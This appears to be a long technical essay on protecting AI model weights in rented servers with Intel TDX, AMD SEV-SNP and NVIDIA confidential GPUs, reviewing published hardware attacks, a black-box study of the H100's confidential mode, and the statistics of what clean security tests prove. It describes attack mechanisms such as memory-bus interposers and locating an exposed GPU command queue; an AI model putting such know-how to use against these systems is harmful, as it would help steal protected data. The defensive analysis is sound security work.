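TDX and SEV-SNP still help an AI company that rents servers if it fears an intruder who takes over the hypervisor remotely, provided that the data centre keeps strangers away from the machines and the company checks whose machine it is using. They do not meet its needs if it fears the operator itself, or a government that can give the operator orders. A contract can make the operator liable for a dishonest technician's actions, but it can't override a court order.

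The company could buy and guard its own servers. It would then not have to trust an outside operator, but someone could still tamper with the servers during delivery. RAND's advice to use TEEs that resist physical attack is therefore hard to follow with current server processors for weights that states may try to steal. Protecting the processor's memory would not be enough either, because the weights are also in GPU memory, which NVIDIA's GPUs leave unencrypted.

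### Why a patch cannot restore freshness

Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it could not change the memory-encryption engine with a microcode update. Even if it could, the computer would still need somewhere to store the counters and a protected root to check them against.

Intel might be able to block the attack described above in firmware by having the TDX Module read each new page-table page back from memory to check that the empty entries had arrived. This would catch the lost write, but it would not protect the ordinary writes that a guest makes while it runs. Checking all of those would be very slow.

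Aliasing attacks give another reason for caution. AMD's firmware fixes dealt with BadRAM, which changed a memory module's configuration before the computer started. Battering RAM defeated those fixes with an interposer that behaved normally during start-up and created aliases later.

### What the proposed mitigations would stop

Intel recommends its cryptographic integrity mode against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM. The mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. Owners have good reason to insist on it where they can, since it also protects a running virtual machine from DDRop's debug attack. But it does not hide repeated values from someone watching the bus, so it should make little difference to TEE.fail. It also does not prevent DDRop from forging attestation.

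AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* recommends memory modules with locked configuration chips. These are a cheap defence against BadRAM, but they do not stop an interposer, which works without modifying the chip.

Checking the identity or location of the processor would help more. Chuang and colleagues suggest that owners accept only specific processors known to be in secure premises, and some blockchain services are introducing such checks. Intel says that platform owners can identify their machines by the certificates they hold. An attacker could then no longer use a key from a server he had bought and broken at home. Of the measures available now, this would probably help a company releasing model weights the most, because the company can add the rule to its key policy without waiting for new hardware. The check fails if the attacker works in the approved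 data centre, since an approved processor with an interposer still has the right identity.

The remaining defense is physical security. The operator can lock the racks, record every visit, and inspect the memory modules on delivery and after maintenance. An owner who distrusts the operator would have to send its own people to do this. Checking for a slow memory bus is no longer enough, because DDRop runs at normal speed.

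A lasting repair needs new hardware. *SecDDR* proposed protecting the connection between the processor and the memory module without the overhead of a full integrity tree. It also warned, four years before DDRop, that an attacker could leave stale data in memory by manipulating the command and address signals. Processor and memory module makers would both have to change their products, and servers already in data centres would stay vulnerable until they were replaced.

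## NVIDIA's confidential GPUs and the testing of closed hardware

A model's weights may take a few minutes to pass through the processor's memory, but they stay in the GPU's memory for as long as the AI service runs, which may be months. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and extended it in the next generation, Blackwell.

NVIDIA has published much less about this mode than Intel has about TDX. The most detailed outside account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University. They had no access to NVIDIA's internal documents and worked out much of the design by watching an H100 run.

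### How the confidential mode works

To provide this protection, a GPU needs a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. The NVIDIA driver inside that machine sets up the GPU and holds the keys for communicating with it, so an attacker who gets into the virtual machine, for instance with StackWarp, can also reach the GPU's data.

The GPU starts in confidential mode as follows:

1. **Secure boot.** Several small processors inside the GPU start one after another, and each runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The last two are the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU, and SEC2, a security processor.
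2. **Isolation.** The GPU reserves most of its memory as a protected region. A firewall stops the host from reading this region and most of the GPU's control registers. NVIDIA also disables the debugging port and the performance counters.
3. **Key exchange.** The driver and the GSP agree on a secret and derive 44 keys from it. The copy engines, which move large amounts of data, use 32 of them.
4. **Attestation.** The GPU combines a secret fused into the chip with measurements of its firmware to produce a signing key, and uses this key to sign its attestation report. A verifier checks a chain of five certificates leading back to NVIDIA, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements in the report with NVIDIA's approved values.

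The driver sends encrypted data to the GPU through shared areas of memory that NVIDIA calls "bounce buffers". Without encryption, an eavesdropper on the link to the GPU could steal the model. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites an earlier attack, Hermes, which reconstructed a neural network exactly from the traffic between a processor and a GPU.

The encryption on this link is stronger than the server memory encryption that TEE.fail and DDRop defeated. The sender and receiver each count their messages, and the count changes how each message is encrypted. Identical messages are therefore encrypted differently, and an old message fails the check if an attacker sends it again. Because messages arrive in order, each channel needs only one counter in each direction, whereas protecting memory this way would require a counter for every block.

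*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) includes protection against interposers among NVIDIA's goals, both on the link to the GPU and on the server's DDR memory. NVIDIA can encrypt its own link, but it relies on Intel and AMD to protect the DDR memory. All three companies' threat models exclude interposer attacks, so customers shouldn't count on this protection.

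### Links between GPUs

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. Hopper's multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, assigns eight GPUs and the four switches between them to one virtual machine. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext, because encrypting it would slow the GPUs down. Attestation covers the switches, so a customer can check what they are running, but this check would not reveal a wiretap on the links.

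NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says that its Blackwell-based HGX B200 and B300 systems can encrypt NVLink traffic across up to eight GPUs. The newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends the protected area to a whole rack of 72 GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

### Whether the weights are encrypted in GPU memory

Published accounts differ on whether the weights are encrypted once they reach the GPU. Asad and Grunseid write that confidential computing keeps them encrypted in GPU memory. Jain and colleagues say that Hopper and Blackwell only control access to this memory and hold the weights there in plaintext, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. Gu and colleagues also say that data must be in plaintext in GPU memory to be processed.

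In NVIDIA's white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur do not say directly whether the GPU's memory is encrypted. They mention keys that "encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", which sounds like memory encryption. But they also describe the GPU moving data into protected memory, decrypting it and then processing it, and they place the encryption engines on the paths into and out of the GPU. This description fits Jain and colleagues' account better. Asad and Grunseid's statement is weak evidence against that account because they measured speed and did not test the memory.

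The weights are therefore probably in plaintext on Hopper and on the large Blackwell systems. But at least one smaller card, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, encrypts traffic to its external video memory. NVIDIA says that Vera Rubin "protects" GPU memory, which could mean encryption or access control.

Plaintext in GPU memory is less exposed to physical attack than plaintext in ordinary memory modules. The memory chips of an H100 are inside the same package as the GPU, so an attacker can't fit an interposer in a socket. Gu and colleagues say that opening the package to probe the connections would be difficult and often destroy the chip. They treat such attacks as outside the threat model.

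A firmware flaw is a bigger worry, because an attacker who gets past the access controls on a GPU with plaintext memory can read the weights immediately. On AMD's processors, an attacker who gets past the reverse map table still finds encrypted memory and needs a further step, such as turning on the debug bit. Jain and colleagues propose software that shuffles the weights around in memory so that a stolen copy is harder to piece together. They describe this as a way to make more work for an attacker, not to keep the weights secret, and it does not protect against a hostile hypervisor.

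### How outsiders reconstructed the design

Gu and colleagues began with NVIDIA's white papers, patents, conference talks and forum posts. The patents gave more technical detail than the white papers, but NVIDIA had worded them to cover many possible designs. To find out which design the H100 used, the researchers watched its software communicate with the hardware.

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its main GPU driver and of a second driver that manages memory shared between the processor and the GPU. The researchers added code to both drivers to record which part of the GPU each request went to. They also found the names of 1,588 management commands in NVIDIA's development kit and used them to interpret the recorded traffic. For closed software, they replaced OpenSSL, the encryption library it uses, with a modified version and logged each call.

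They then copied the shared memory from the hypervisor to see what a hostile host could read. They also scanned the GPU's 16 megabytes of control registers, four bytes at a time, with confidential mode off and then on. With it off, 7.94% of the roughly 4.2 million reads returned a value other than zero or an error, compared with only 1,042 reads, or about 0.02%, with it on. The firewall was clearly working, but the researchers could not tell what most of those 1,042 registers do, and they asked NVIDIA to explain why the host needs them.

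The server had eight H100s, but its software allowed only one at a time in confidential mode, so the researchers could not test the links between GPUs.

### What the host could see

Gu and colleagues identified six routes by which data travel between the virtual machine and the GPU.

| Route | What it carries | What a hostile host can learn or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Management commands and replies | The contents are encrypted, but the host can read and change the queue positions and headers |
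| Memory transfers through the GSP | Data exchanged with the main driver | The contents are encrypted, but timing may reveal the size of a transfer |
| Memory faults | Error reports | The contents are encrypted, but a pointer shows when a new fault occurs |
| Unified virtual memory | Commands for managing memory shared by the processor and GPU | Most of it is encrypted, but the queue for SEC2 is exposed |
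| Memory scrubbing | Commands to erase memory that is no longer needed | The host can read the signed commands and change the signals that report completion |
| CUDA | Weights, other user data, and the programs that process them | Unknown |

The exposed command queue was easy to find. The driver keeps a table of the queue's addresses in shared memory, and the first entry is the address of the table itself. An attacker can find the table by searching memory for a page that begins with its own address, then use the table to locate the pointers that determine which command the GPU reads next.

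Gu and colleagues say that changing these pointers could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, but they do not report trying it. Each command has a sequence number, so the GPU might reject one that arrived out of order.

The memory scrubbing problem comes from the hardware. SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it, so it cannot securely signal to the driver that it has finished erasing memory. If a host forged this signal, the driver might reuse memory that still held old data. The researchers did not demonstrate this attack either.

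The researchers did not obtain a model's weights or a user's prompts, but their findings contradict Nertney and Mandakolathur, who write that "any request or response that enters or exits the GPU must be encrypted" and that the bounce buffers contain only encrypted data. Some data in shared memory were signed but readable, and some had no protection. The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team and recommended encrypting the exposed data and hiding the timing differences. They do not say how NVIDIA responded.

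### What the researchers could not see

The study's biggest gap is CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs, because the weights pass through it. The CUDA software is closed and mostly bypasses the open drivers. The researchers logged calls to OpenSSL and saw CUDA fetch keys for SEC2 and the copy engines. This suggests that CUDA encrypts the data, but they could not trace the data from end to end. They label the rest of their account of CUDA as speculation.

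A simple experiment could have narrowed this gap. A tester could load a file with an unusual repeated pattern in place of the weights, then search the shared memory for that pattern from the hypervisor. Finding it would prove a leak. If the search found nothing, that would rule out only the crudest mistakes, but even those have not been ruled out yet.

The researchers also could not examine the firmware of the GPU's internal processors. NVIDIA has encrypted firmware on some of its GPUs since before Hopper, which makes it harder for both attackers and independent testers to study. It was also unclear which processor performed attestation. According to an NVIDIA talk, it was one of the internal processors, but according to the patents, it was SEC2. Gu and colleagues say that this makes no difference to security because both processors are trusted, but a tester would need to know which firmware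 to attack.

Some of the study's reassuring conclusions depend on this unseen firmware. For example, an attacker can change the exposed SEC2 queue to point to their own commands. The researchers thought this attack would probably fail because SEC2 checks the signature on each command. If SEC2's firmware checks signatures incorrectly, the exposed queue could be a serious vulnerability. Google's reviewers had a similar problem with MCHECK.

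### Black-box and white-box testing compared

Gu and colleagues' study was close to black-box testing, in which testers have only what a customer has. It wasn't fully black-box because NVIDIA publishes some of its driver code. Google's reviews of Intel and AMD were white-box tests.

A white-box test needs the vendor's consent, its engineers' time, and usually some agreement about what the testers may publish. A black-box team can start without asking anyone, but it has to work out the design first. Much of *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* explains facts that NVIDIA's engineers already knew. With their help, the researchers could have spent more time looking for flaws.

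Access to the code also makes mistakes in rarely used steps easier to find. Google's reviewers found the exit-path flaw in TDX by reading the code. An outsider who tried an invalid address would probably have seen only an ordinary shutdown.

But black-box tests can find serious flaws too. The CISPA team found StackWarp without AMD's design files. Testers who work from a vendor's documents may not think to try undocumented control bits. Black-box testers also examine the finished product, so they can find where it differs from the vendor's description, as Gu and colleagues did with the bounce buffers.

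The biggest difference is that the NVIDIA study left more questions unanswered. Google's reviewers could ask Intel why a suspicious piece of code was safe, though they sometimes had to take the answer on trust. Gu and colleagues had to leave the 1,042 registers unexplained and the CUDA route marked "unknown".

The best arrangement is to give testers both the source code and production hardware, as AMD did for Google's 2022 review and Intel did for the review of TDX 1.5. For NVIDIA, this would mean providing the source code for the GSP and SEC2 firmware and the CUDA driver, along with a server with several GPUs in confidential mode. SEC2 would be a good place to start because so much of the system's security depends on its checks.

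### Is GPU security still unknown?

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) states that nobody yet knew how secure TEEs on AI accelerators were in practice, because of "a lack of independent testing". It also says that most implementations could not protect several accelerators together. That is now out of date, because Blackwell can protect eight GPUs together and NVIDIA offers protection for a whole rack.

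The first statement is now too broad for the H100. Gu and colleagues examined five of its six data routes and measured how much its firewall blocks. Outsiders have also tested attestation. Census Labs checked its core steps, and the TEE.fail team bypassed it with a GPU report from another computer.

These tests leave the firmware and the CUDA route largely unexamined, and much other research on confidential GPUs measures speed. In June 2026, *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) still described the security guarantees of combined CPU and GPU systems for AI as insufficiently studied. Its own experiments mainly measured performance, but it did point out a practical weakness in services that use Kubernetes, a common system for managing software across many servers. A Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read its data, however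 secure the GPU is. *EnclaveX* addresses this by releasing keys only to an application that has passed its own attestation check.

Researchers have also attacked NVIDIA GPUs through side channels, code injection and weak isolation between customers sharing a GPU. Gu and colleagues note that these attacks usually assume direct access to the victim's GPU, which the confidential mode is supposed to deny to the host. They would become relevant if an attacker broke into the virtual machine.

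NVIDIA may have commissioned tests that it has not published. Its white paper treats certifications as out of scope, so a company planning to store valuable weights on these GPUs should ask NVIDIA for any test reports and check whether they cover SEC2, the GSP and CUDA.

It should also ask which GPU generation the testers used. Gu and colleagues tested single H100s with driver versions 550 and 570, and the driver code suggests that Blackwell can start the GSP differently, through SEC2. They also could not test Blackwell's NVLink encryption, since their GPUs did not have it.

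## What a test that finds nothing can support

Gu and colleagues did not manage to read any weights from an H100, and by the time Google's reviewers finished with TDX 1.0, Intel had dealt with every vulnerability the reviewers knew of. A buyer would like to estimate from such a result the probability that an exploitable flaw remains. That probability depends on how likely a flaw was before the test and how likely the test was to find it, both of which are hard to know.

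### Whether any test can show absence

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in *Structured programming*, and more famously in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. His reason was that programs have so many possible inputs that testers can only try a tiny sample. A function that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 10^22 years to try them all.

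*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on Dijkstra's remark, points out that a tester can rule out bugs in a function with few possible inputs by trying them all, and that Dijkstra knew this. Some checks on a TEE can be nearly exhaustive. Google's reviewers counted nearly 3,000 control registers on one Xeon, so at 64 bits each, a tester could flip all of the roughly 192,000 bits one at a time. But there are about 18 billion pairs of bits, and the effect of a bit may depend on what another thread is doing, as it did with StackWarp.

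Dijkstra said that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence. *Dijkstra's Aircraft* (Brucker, 2016) objects to using this remark to dismiss testing in favour of mathematical proof. It asks which aircraft the reader would take, and few people would board one that had never flown, however good the proofs about its software. Dijkstra was right that testing can't give certainty, but it can give good grounds for confidence.

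In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argues that one successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure. Protection has to last into the future, so a period without known attacks doesn't prove that a system is secure. AMD's customers used SEV-SNP for four years before anyone reported StackWarp, a flaw that had been there the whole time.

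As a result, nothing can refute the claim that a system is insecure, or that it needs one more safeguard. Herley used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but anyone who thinks the password is unsafe can reply that nobody has attacked it yet. Similarly, an owner of model weights could keep ordering penetration tests forever and never learn from experience which ones were a waste of money.

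A commenter on *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, objected that security is a matter of degree and depends on whether the attacker is "your neighbor or the NSA". This is a sensible use of the word, but Herley had already considered it. Even if customers with a safeguard suffer as many thefts as customers without it, the safeguard may still be useful, because the attack may be rare or because the safeguard, like a lifeboat, only matters in an emergency.

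Another reply is to define security as meeting a list of goals that testers can check. Herley accepts that testers can check these goals, but an attacker may use a method the list doesn't cover, as the DDRop researchers did. Proofs have a similar limit because they start from assumptions about the attacker.

Herley's partial solution is to state the conditions under which a claim would be false. "TDX is secure" is too vague for this. A test can refute a narrower claim, such as "Five specialists with the source code and a server cannot read a guest's memory from the hypervisor within five months", but that claim is much weaker than the assurance a buyer wants.

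Even a well-stated claim may leave out the property that matters. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, gives the example of Markup, an image-cropping tool that Google introduced with Android 9 in 2018. Five years later, researchers found that the cropped-out part of the image was still in the file. A tester who checked only the displayed image would have missed this.

### Random trials, and attackers who choose

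Even without certainty, statistics might put a limit on the failure rate. Suppose a system fails on a fraction f of its inputs. The chance that it handles n randomly chosen inputs without failing is (1 − f)^n, which is about 5% when f is 3/n. So after n clean trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials, the limit is about 0.3%.

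The rule can be useful in security testing. Suppose AMD tested its repair for StackWarp by running the researchers' attack on a password check 50 times on a repaired processor, and the attack never worked. The rule would then limit the attack's success rate to about 6%. It applies because the attack stays the same and only the machine's timing varies at random. But a 6% success rate would be enough for an attacker who can try thousands of times, and the experiment doesn't cover a modified attack.

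The rule does not help when an attacker chooses the inputs. The exit-path flaw in TDX 1.0 appeared only if the host supplied an invalid address. Ordinary hosts have no reason to do that, so a million ordinary start-ups would probably have produced no failures. The rule would then have correctly put the failure rate in ordinary use below three in a million. That low rate is no protection against an attacker, who supplies the invalid address on purpose.

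Testing with uniformly random inputs can still miss a vulnerability. If a program misbehaves on only one 64-bit value, a billion random trials have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of hitting it, though someone who reads the code may spot the value in minutes.

Even when no attacker is trying to cause a failure, tests that find none support only modest claims. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered the requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no opinion about it. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is then t/(t + s). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For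 an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failing, or about 114,000 years.

Fixing faults as testing finds them brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini found in the records of one command and control system that after 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, which leaves the rarer ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Such a fault hardly affects reliability, but it could be a serious vulnerability, because an attacker who knows how to trigger it can do so deliberately.

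In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that faster computers had made much longer tests feasible. But other doubts then become more important, such as whether testers can trust the test oracle, the part of the test that decides if a result is correct. In Fabricked, for example, SEV-SNP reported a successful initialisation even though the safe table had never reached memory, so a test that relied on this report could have run a billion times without revealing the problem. The limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed numerical limit, as some readers had assumed they had.

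They also distinguished evidence that failures are rare from evidence for a "probability of perfection", the chance that a system has no faults. When an attacker chooses the inputs, evidence of the second kind is closer to what a buyer needs.

### How far one clean test should move a buyer

Littlewood and Strigini say that some engineers they respect refuse to put probabilities on design faults because they think the numbers encourage self-delusion. That is a real danger, but a simple model shows which assumptions a conclusion depends on. The numbers in the models below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real product.

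Suppose that a product has an exploitable flaw with probability p, and that if the flaw is there, the test finds it with probability d, the detection probability. Suppose also that testers never report a flaw that doesn't exist. If the test finds nothing, the probability that the flaw is there is:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If p = 0.9 and d = 0.7, then out of 100 such products, 90 have a flaw and the testers catch 63 of them. The other 37 products pass, but 27 of those have a flaw that the testers missed. A product that passes therefore has a 27/37, or 73%, chance of being flawed. A clean result lowers the buyer's estimate from 90% to 73%, which is useful but a much smaller drop than most people would expect from a test that catches 70% of flaws.

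| Probability of a flaw before the test | After a clean test with d = 0.5 | d = 0.7 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 73% | 47% | 8% |
| 50% | 33% | 23% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 5% | 3% | 1% | 0.1% |

The starting probability of a flaw matters as much as the quality of the test, and it depends largely on judgement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, say that expert judgement will inevitably remain part of such claims. A starting probability of 90% doesn't seem unduly pessimistic for TDX or SEV-SNP, because researchers kept finding flaws after each had passed an expert review.

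A vendor may argue for a lower starting figure because its development process is good. Littlewood and Strigini worked out how far a track record can support this. If a process has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After four flawless products in a row, the chance of a flaw in the fifth would still be one in six, and no TEE maker has shown that it has such a record.

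### When there may be several flaws

Suppose the number of flaws in a large product follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, with a mean of 12. Testers find each flaw with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and the vendor repairs everything they find. On average, 2.4 flaws remain, and the chance that none remain is e^−2.4, or about 9%.

For a 95% chance that no flaws remain, the expected number left has to fall to 0.051, so the testers need a detection probability of about 0.996. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 would halve the expected number of missed flaws, but the chance that none remain would still be only 30%.

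This assumes that every repair works. Google's reviewers found that AMD had only partly fixed an earlier SEV flaw, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault. If one repair in ten fails, the expected number of remaining flaws rises to about 3.4, and the chance that none remain drops below 4%.

A long list of findings can also be evidence that the code is poor and that more flaws remain, even though each repair makes the product safer. Suppose the developers were either careful, with a mean of 4 flaws, or careless, with a mean of 20, and the buyer considers both equally likely. Testers again find 80% of the flaws. If they find three, the developers were almost certainly careful, and about 0.8 flaws remain on average. If they find ten, there is a 96% chance that the developers were careless, and about 3.9 flaws remain on average after the vendor has repaired all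 ten.

The number of flaws a test finds depends on both how many the product had and how good the testers were. Ten findings could come from an excellent team testing a product with 12 flaws, or from a team that finds one in five testing a product with 50. The 76 vulnerabilities from Intel's hackathons are ambiguous in this way, and so is the result of a test that finds nothing.

### Measuring the detection probability

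Nobody knows the detection probability of a real penetration test, and a single figure would be misleading because a team's chance of finding a flaw depends on the flaw. In 2025, Google's team was well equipped to find errors in TDX's migration code but had no chance of finding the DDRop attack, because it wasn't testing the memory bus. None of the three published reviews of TDX covered MCHECK's source code, so their chance of finding a coding mistake there was close to zero.

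One way to estimate d is to plant flaws. An engineer outside the test team secretly adds, say, 20 flaws to a copy of the code, and the team searches it as usual. If the team finds 14, the estimate of d is 0.7. But 20 is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.88. In the first model, with p at 0.9, the probability that a real flaw remains after a clean result would then be between 52% and 83%.

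If the team finds all 20 planted flaws, its chance of missing any given flaw could still be as high as about 15%, by the rule of three. To support a detection probability of 0.996, the team would have to find about 750 planted flaws without missing one.

Planted flaws also have to be as hard to find as real ones. They are likely to be too easy to find, because deleting a bounds check is much easier than inventing something as intricate as Fabricked, and this makes the testers look better than they are. The engineer could instead put back flaws that the vendor has repaired, but testers may recognise them from published advisories, and an AI tool may have seen them in training. Planting flaws also works better in firmware and simulated hardware than in finished chips.

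Independent discoveries sometimes give a rough idea of d. Google's report on TDX 1.0 describes three coding errors in the TDX Module, and Intel had already found two of them. This suggests Intel was catching about two thirds of such errors, but with only three cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 99%.

### Why a second team may add little

If two teams search independently and each has a 70% chance of finding a given flaw (d = 0.7), the chance that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If the chance of a flaw was 90% before testing (p = 0.9), it falls to 73% after one clean test and 45% after two. If the second team always misses the same flaws as the first, it stays at 73% after the second test.

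Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem in safety engineering. Companies sometimes have separate teams write two or more versions of a critical program, hoping the versions won't fail on the same inputs. In experiments this improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the failures had been independent. One reason is that the teams make similar mistakes. Another is that some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too, even if the teams never communicate.

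The same reasoning applies to testers. In the earlier example of a product with an average of 12 flaws, suppose that nine are easy and three are hard, and that each team has a 0.99 probability of finding each easy flaw and a 0.23 probability of finding each hard one. The average probability is still 0.8, so the first team still leaves 2.4 flaws on average. A second team reduces this to 1.8, compared with about 0.5 if all the flaws were equally difficult. The chance that no flaws remain after both teams have tested is 17% instead of 62%.

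Similar training, tools and exclusions make the overlap worse, so a buyer may learn more from a team that works differently than from another similar team. Böhme gives the example of Suricata, an open-source program that detects network intrusions. Years of fuzzing had missed a one-line division by zero that could disrupt the service, and someone found it in a careful manual audit.

### Estimating the total from the overlap of two reviews

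Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch is roughly the share of all the fish that they caught the first time. This method, called capture-recapture, can in principle also estimate the number of flaws in a system. Suppose one team finds ten flaws and another finds eight, with four in common. The first team found half of the second team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 20. Together the teams found 14 different flaws, which would leave about six undiscovered.

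Capture-recapture estimates the total number of flaws from the overlap between two teams' findings, so the first team's findings must stay unrepaired until the second team has finished. If the vendor repairs them before the second team starts, that team can't find them again, and the overlap will be zero however many flaws remain.

In TDX 1.5, Microsoft and Intel found six vulnerabilities, and Google later found five others. The simple formula for estimating the total number of vulnerabilities divides by the number found by both reviews, which is zero here. A common correction for small samples gives a total of 41, but that estimate is meaningless in this case.

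Hard flaws cause the opposite error, making the estimate too low. In the example with nine easy flaws and three hard ones, both teams find nearly all the easy ones, so their lists are very similar. With the average results, the formula gives a total of 10.3 flaws, of which the teams have found 10.2. This suggests that only 0.1 flaws remain, when the true average is 1.8.

To use the method properly, a vendor would have to give both teams the same frozen version and keep their findings separate until both had finished. It would still have to allow for flaws that are hard to find. It would also have to delay some repairs and pay for duplicate findings, so it has little incentive to use the method this way.

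### Estimates of residual risk from fuzzing

Fuzzers run millions of inputs, so they produce much more data than a human review, but testers have had no good way to interpret a fuzzing campaign that finds nothing. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, cites an argument by Hamlet and Taylor that testing without finding a vulnerability, however long it continues, gives no confidence that none exists. He proposes using statistics from ecology to estimate the remaining risk instead.

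In his framework, each path through a program is like a species, and each test input is like a caught animal. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably more to discover. The Good-Turing estimator divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals caught to estimate the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species. If a fuzzer has run a million inputs and 20 paths have appeared only once, the next input has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of taking a new path. An input that triggers an undiscovered bug also does something new, so this estimate is an approximate upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a bug.

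*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) tested these estimates on real programs and found that the Good-Turing estimate was usually too high for "blackbox" fuzzing, where the fuzzer doesn't learn from earlier results. One reason is that a single unusual input can reach a thousand new pieces of code at once, and the estimator counts each piece separately. The paper's own estimator counts inputs instead. On four programs with known bugs, it was far more accurate but still erred on the safe side, overestimating the risk of finding a bug by a factor of roughly 40 to 350.

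Most modern fuzzers are "greybox", meaning they keep inputs that reach new code and build further inputs from them. The chance of finding a particular bug therefore rises during the campaign. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially understate the risk in greybox campaigns, so an engineer may stop far too early. They proposed new estimators for greybox fuzzing, but Lee and Böhme found that one of them, Reset, was at least 100 times too low on every program they tried, and another was typically 10 to 100 times too high. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues report that building new inputs from earlier ones also prevents accurate estimates of how much code a fuzzer can reach.

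These methods can help a tester decide when to stop a campaign, but they provide weak evidence that a product is secure. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reachable Coverage* that a fuzzer cannot find bugs in code it can't reach. A fuzzer also misses flaws that its checks don't recognise, such as a secret leaking through timing when it only looks for crashes.

A small risk per input can also sound more reassuring than it is. Böhme uses a limit of 10^−8 on the risk per input as an example of a guarantee that a client might want. At 1,000 inputs per second, a fuzzer runs 100 million inputs in about 28 hours. If the true risk were close to the limit, an attacker with the same fuzzer would have a good chance of finding a vulnerability in that time.

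### The attacker needs only one flaw

Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that the statistics favour the attacker. He imagined a defender, Brian, who does ten million hours of testing a year and finds 100,000 bugs, and an attacker, Paddy, who finds one. The chance that Brian has already found Paddy's bug is only 10%, which implies that the software has about a million bugs. After ten years Brian will have found that bug, but by then Paddy will have found nine more.

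The argument depends on a product having a huge number of flaws, as Anderson acknowledged. If a product had 12 flaws and testers found 80% of them, an attacker who found one at random would have an 80% chance of finding one the testers already knew about. This is a good reason to keep the trusted computing base small. But attackers may not find flaws at random. The defender does better if attackers and testers both find the easy flaws, because their findings overlap more, and worse if attackers concentrate on parts that the testers excluded, such as the memory bus.

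Defenders also face more than one attacker. Suppose 2.4 flaws remain on average and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one. A single attacker then has a 21% chance of finding at least one flaw. If ten attackers search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 79%. Even one flaw makes the clean test result wrong, though it may not be enough to steal the weights if other layers of defence hold.

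### How a clean result loses value

A test result covers one version of a product and what testers knew how to look for at the time. Products change, as TDX did when Intel added live migration, and so do attack methods. Böhme describes seL4, an operating system kernel whose developers had formally proved that it kept information confidential. Nobody had since made the kernel less secure, but four years later Spectre showed that an attacker could extract secrets through speculative execution, which the proof did not cover.

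Böhme also argues that a system may appear secure only until someone has a reason to attack it. For several years, hackers broke each new iPhone's restrictions within weeks of its release, despite Apple's strong security team, because there was a large market for doing so. Valuable model weights give attackers a new reason to study TEEs. Years without a known theft would not be much reassurance, because TEEs mostly protected less valuable data during that time.

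Better AI tools have a similar effect because they make searching easier. Suppose again that 2.4 flaws remain on average and that an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each. If a new tool raises this to 50%, the attacker's chance of finding at least one flaw rises from 21% to 70%. The product has not changed, and the old test report is still accurate about what the testers found.

Swidowski and colleagues' 2026 report on TDX 1.5 gives some evidence that this is happening. Their search with Gemini led to three of the five vulnerabilities and took less than a week of work, which is quick enough to repeat whenever a better model becomes available.

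Gemini was not good at finding logic errors, and a model that also found those well would reduce the value of old tests that found nothing much more. Search methods can also improve without AI, as they did with the automated search that found StackWarp.

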